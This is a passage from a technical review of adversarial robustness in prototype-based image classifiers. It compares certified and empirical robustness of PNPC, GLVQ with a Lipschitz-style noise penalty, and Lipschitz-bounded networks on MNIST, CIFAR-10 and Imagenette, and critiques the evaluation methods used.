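| Globally robust network | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% |
| Network with orthogonal convolutions | 98.1% | 61.0% | 75.5% |

The nearest-training-image classifier uses every training image as a prototype. It has almost the same clean accuracy as PNPC but much lower robust accuracy, so learning the prototypes improves robustness.

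PNPC has the best guarantee in the table, but it may not be the most robust classifier. Its certified accuracy of 73.0% is exactly its true robust accuracy. The globally robust network's true robust accuracy could be between 62.8% and 81.9%, because the proof is loose and the attack may have missed adversarial examples.

The ranking also depends on the norm. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the best prototype classifier had a certified accuracy of 80.76%, against 93.0% for a neural network trained with CROWN-IBP, a refinement of interval bound propagation. Prototypes did well when one classifier had to resist attacks in several norms. PNPC was provably correct on 85.8% of MNIST images under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with budgets of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, compared with 79.2% for a neural network trained to resist all three.

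### CIFAR-10 under a perceptual distance

Comparing pixels works for centred digits but not for photographs. Two photographs of the same cat can differ in almost every pixel if the cat has moved slightly. On CIFAR-10, PNPC classified only 49.2% of clean images correctly, with a certified accuracy of 41.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

Voráček and Hein therefore switched to LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. LPIPS passes both images through AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and collects the features from several layers. It scales the feature vector at each position to length 1, then measures the Euclidean distance between the two sets of features. Voráček and Hein placed their prototypes in this feature space. They also tightened the certificate by using the fact that the scaled features have known lengths and are never negative.

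This classifier reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy under LPIPS. An attack designed for this distance left 70.3% of images correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy is between 40.5% and 70.3%. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues had trained a larger network, a ResNet-50, on attacks within an LPIPS budget. That network had 71.6% clean accuracy, and attacks reduced this to 9.8%.

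The 40.5% is not comparable with results for an ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change to each pixel, because an LPIPS budget limits the change to AlexNet's features. A barely visible change to the pixels can produce a large change in those features, which puts it outside the LPIPS budget, so the certificate does not cover it. Voráček and Hein also tested the classifier with ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255.

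This classifier has the same weakness as the deep prototype defences when distance is measured in pixels, because AlexNet has no useful limit on how much it stretches distances.

### Training a feature map not to stretch

Khan and colleagues tried to limit the stretching during training. For each training image $x_i$, they create a neighbour $y_i$ by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value. They then penalise the network if the features of the two are too far apart:

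$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_i\Big[\|\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(y_i)\|_2^2-L^2\|x_i-y_i\|_2^2\Big]_+ .$$

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero, so the penalty applies only when the feature map stretches the distance by more than a factor of $L$.

Here, $L$ is a target that the feature map may not meet. On MNIST, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and noise on all 784 pixels typically has a Euclidean length of 2.8. With $L$ set to 0.032, the features can move by about 0.09 without a penalty.

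Training has two stages. The first trains the feature map together with an ordinary final layer, using the loss above. The second freezes the feature map and fits one GLVQ prototype per class. Each prototype starts as a random training image and remains an image, so a person can look at it. The classifier passes the prototypes through the feature map and compares their features with those of the input.

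The penalty has three settings:

- $L$ sets how much stretching is free. A smaller value does not guarantee a larger safe radius, because the margin shrinks too, and Khan and colleagues do not report the margins. They found that the penalty was almost inactive for targets of about 0.7 or more. Training with 0.032 was nearly the same as training with 0, which penalises any movement at all.
- $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the classification loss. Khan and colleagues used 10. Larger values reduce stretching but can lower clean accuracy.
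- $\sigma$ sets how far from the training images the network checks for stretching. If it is too small, the feature map may stretch distances freely further out. If it is too large, the limit is easier to satisfy, because the allowed movement keeps growing with distance while the actual movement of the features levels off. The values were 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other datasets.

Random noise takes little compute to generate, so the penalty adds only one extra pass through the feature map per batch, far less than adversarial training needs.

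### The experiments

Khan and colleagues compared six classifiers on each of three datasets. They trained one feature map with the penalty and one without it, and combined each with three final classifiers: the ordinary final layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which maximises the gap between classes, and GLVQ prototypes. The three classifiers on each map share the same frozen features, so any difference between them must come from the final classifier or from how the attack works against it.

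The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, reduced to 64×64 pixels. The feature maps were small, with two convolutional layers and 16 features for MNIST, and three layers and 64 features for the others. Each result is an average over five splits of the training data.

The attacks on each classifier were FGSM, PGD and C&W. PGD used 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other datasets, with one random start. The C&W result is the average ℓ2 length of the change needed for the attack to succeed. The table gives results for GLVQ prototypes with and without the penalty. The last two rows compare training images with their noisy neighbours, for feature maps trained with the penalty.

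| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no penalty | 97.82% | 79.18% | 76.40% |
| Clean accuracy, with penalty | 98.09% | 76.49% | 67.19% |
| Change needed by C&W, no penalty | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| Change needed by C&W, with penalty | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |
| Pairs stretched beyond the target | 25.2% | 95.2% | 55.1% |
| Average stretch (target 0.032) | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.041 |

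The MNIST results are the clearest. Under PGD at a budget of 0.20, GLVQ with the penalty kept about 52.9% accuracy, while all three classifiers without the penalty fell to almost zero. Under FGSM, it kept about 81% at 0.20 and 43% at 0.40. With the penalty, the C&W attack had to change the image almost twice as much as without it. This change is measured in pixels, so the network cannot have caused the increase just by shrinking its features.

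Yet prototypes without a feature map are more robust on this dataset. Saralajew and colleagues' GLVQ classifier has a certified accuracy of about 80% at the larger budget of 0.3. The deep version gains less than two percentage points in clean accuracy but loses the certificate and much of the robustness.

On CIFAR-10, GLVQ with the penalty was the most robust of the six classifiers under FGSM and PGD. But with or without the penalty, C&W needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.194, well below the usual budget of 0.5. It needed a similar 0.17 against a network with Max-Mahalanobis centres, and that defence failed almost completely at 8/255, so any robustness GLVQ has at 8/255 is likely to be small.

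On Imagenette, the penalty lowered GLVQ's clean accuracy by more than nine points, partly because training had not finished after the fixed 50 epochs. Under PGD, the SVM with the penalty did best wherever accuracy was still substantial, and GLVQ with the penalty came second. Under FGSM, GLVQ with the penalty did best at budgets of about 4/255 and above. At the largest budget, about 17/255, its accuracy was 10.8%, against 3.7% for the next-best model. The PGD ranking deserves more weight because PGD is the stronger attack, although Khan and colleagues treat the FGSM results as their main evidence on this dataset because they varied less between splits.

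An earlier, shorter version of this work reported clearer gains. Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, set the target $L$ to 1, used FGSM as the only attack, and found that GLVQ with the penalty consistently beat the other classifiers on all three datasets. In the longer paper, Khan and colleagues warn that in preliminary experiments with $L=1$, they had mistakenly included the penalty in the loss that the attack maximised, which made the classifier look much more robust than it was. They do not say whether this affected the shorter paper's published results. But they also found that the penalty is almost inactive at $L=1$, so it is hard to see how the penalty could have produced those gains.

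### Prototypes or penalty?

The C&W results on MNIST separate the effect of the penalty from that of the prototypes. With the ordinary final layer and no penalty, the attack needed an average change of 0.91. This rose to 1.79 with only the penalty, 1.57 with only prototypes, and 2.93 with both. Each addition alone roughly doubled the change needed, and their combined effect was close to the product of their separate effects.

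On the photographs, the prototypes seem to matter more than the penalty. On CIFAR-10, GLVQ without the penalty was more robust than the ordinary final layer and the SVM, and adding the penalty did not change GLVQ's C&W result. The Imagenette figures are less reliable. The change needed to fool the ordinary final layer without the penalty differed by 0.10 between two runs (0.36 and 0.46), while GLVQ with and without the penalty differed by only 0.027.

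Khan and colleagues conclude that the choice of final classifier has the largest effect. They explain this by saying that a nearest-prototype rule has a built-in margin, while an ordinary final layer has none. This explanation is doubtful when each class has only one prototype. If $w_j$ is the feature vector of the prototype for class $j$, then

$$-\|\varphi(x)-w_j\|_2^2=2\langle w_j,\varphi(x)\rangle-\|w_j\|_2^2-\|\varphi(x)\|_2^2 .$$

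The last term is the same for every class, so it does not affect which class is chosen. The remaining terms form a linear score with weights $2w_j$ and a constant $-\|w_j\|_2^2$. All three final classifiers therefore have flat boundaries in the same feature space, and an image has a well-defined distance to the boundary under each of them. GLVQ may place its boundaries better, but it does not provide a different kind of protection.

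The attacks may also account for some of the difference. FGSM and PGD maximised the cross-entropy when attacking the ordinary final layer and the SVM, but maximised the GLVQ loss when attacking the prototypes. The choice of loss can change measured robustness considerably, as it did for the Max-Mahalanobis network. Since all three classifiers have linear scores, the same attack on score differences would work on all of them and give a fairer comparison.

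The SVM usually gained less from the penalty than GLVQ did, which is a further problem for the theory. According to the theory, limiting the stretch should help any classifier with a wide margin in feature space, regardless of how it was trained. Khan and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

### What random noise misses

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness of these classifiers is empirical. The feature map exceeded the limit for a quarter of the sampled pairs on MNIST and for nearly all of them on CIFAR-10. Raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 100 reduced these rates to 4.1% and 40.1%, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.5% to 67.0%. On Imagenette, the same increase lowered clean accuracy from 66.5% to 30.7%.

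Even a violation rate of zero on these pairs would not prove that the feature map stays within the limit. Random noise spreads over all directions, whereas an attacker chooses the one that the feature map stretches most. Suppose a feature map for MNIST stretches distances by 0.9 in one of the 784 directions and ignores all the others. Typically, only $1/\sqrt{784}=1/28$ of the noise's length lies in that direction, so the measured stretch is about 0.032. The feature map would meet the target on average, although its Lipschitz constant is 28 times the measured stretch.

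A linear map from 784 inputs to 16 features responds to at most 16 independent directions, so its largest stretch is at least $\sqrt{784/16}=7$ times its root-mean-square stretch under random noise. If the trained networks are roughly linear over the distances the noise covers, the average of 0.028 on MNIST implies a true constant of at least 0.2. The same calculation for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and 64 features, gives at least 0.56, more than 17 times the target. Dividing the margin by 0.032 would therefore greatly overestimate the safe radius.

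Enough random samples would in principle reveal every violation, but noise almost never lines up with a single direction out of hundreds. Searching for the neighbour that the feature map stretches most would find the violations sooner, but that search is an attack, and running it for every image would bring back the computational burden of adversarial training.

The tests were also limited. Khan and colleagues left AutoAttack to future work and ran PGD with only one random start. Their networks were far smaller than those in most CIFAR-10 studies. Larger networks may be more accurate, but they also have more layers that can amplify a small change.

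### Limiting the stretch by design

A certificate needs a limit on stretching that holds in every direction, which can be found by limiting each layer separately. If three layers can each stretch distances by a factor of at most 2, the whole network cannot stretch them by more than $2\times2\times2=8$. Orthogonal layers preserve distances, so a network built from them and from activation functions that do not stretch distances has an $L$ of at most 1. The product is often a loose bound, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. But it is guaranteed to hold, regardless of which neighbours were sampled during training.

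Globally robust networks, which Klas Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, use such a bound during training. In Voráček and Hein's comparison on CIFAR-10, one of these networks had 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Prototypes on pixels had 41.9% certified accuracy in the same comparison. Khan and colleagues' GLVQ classifier with the penalty has about the same clean accuracy as the network, but no certified accuracy at any budget. Later networks may well have improved on the 2021 result.

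The certified ℓ2 budget of 36/255, about 0.14, is less than a third of the usual 0.5. It is also far smaller than the Euclidean length of a full ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255, which is 1.74, so the guarantee provides little information about accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

Prototypes could replace the final layer of such a network, and their margin divided by the proven $L$ would then be a valid certificate in pixel space. Khan and colleagues did not test this combination. With one prototype per class, the prototype layer would still be a linear classifier, so any gain in robustness would have to come from where training places the prototypes and how it shapes the features around them.
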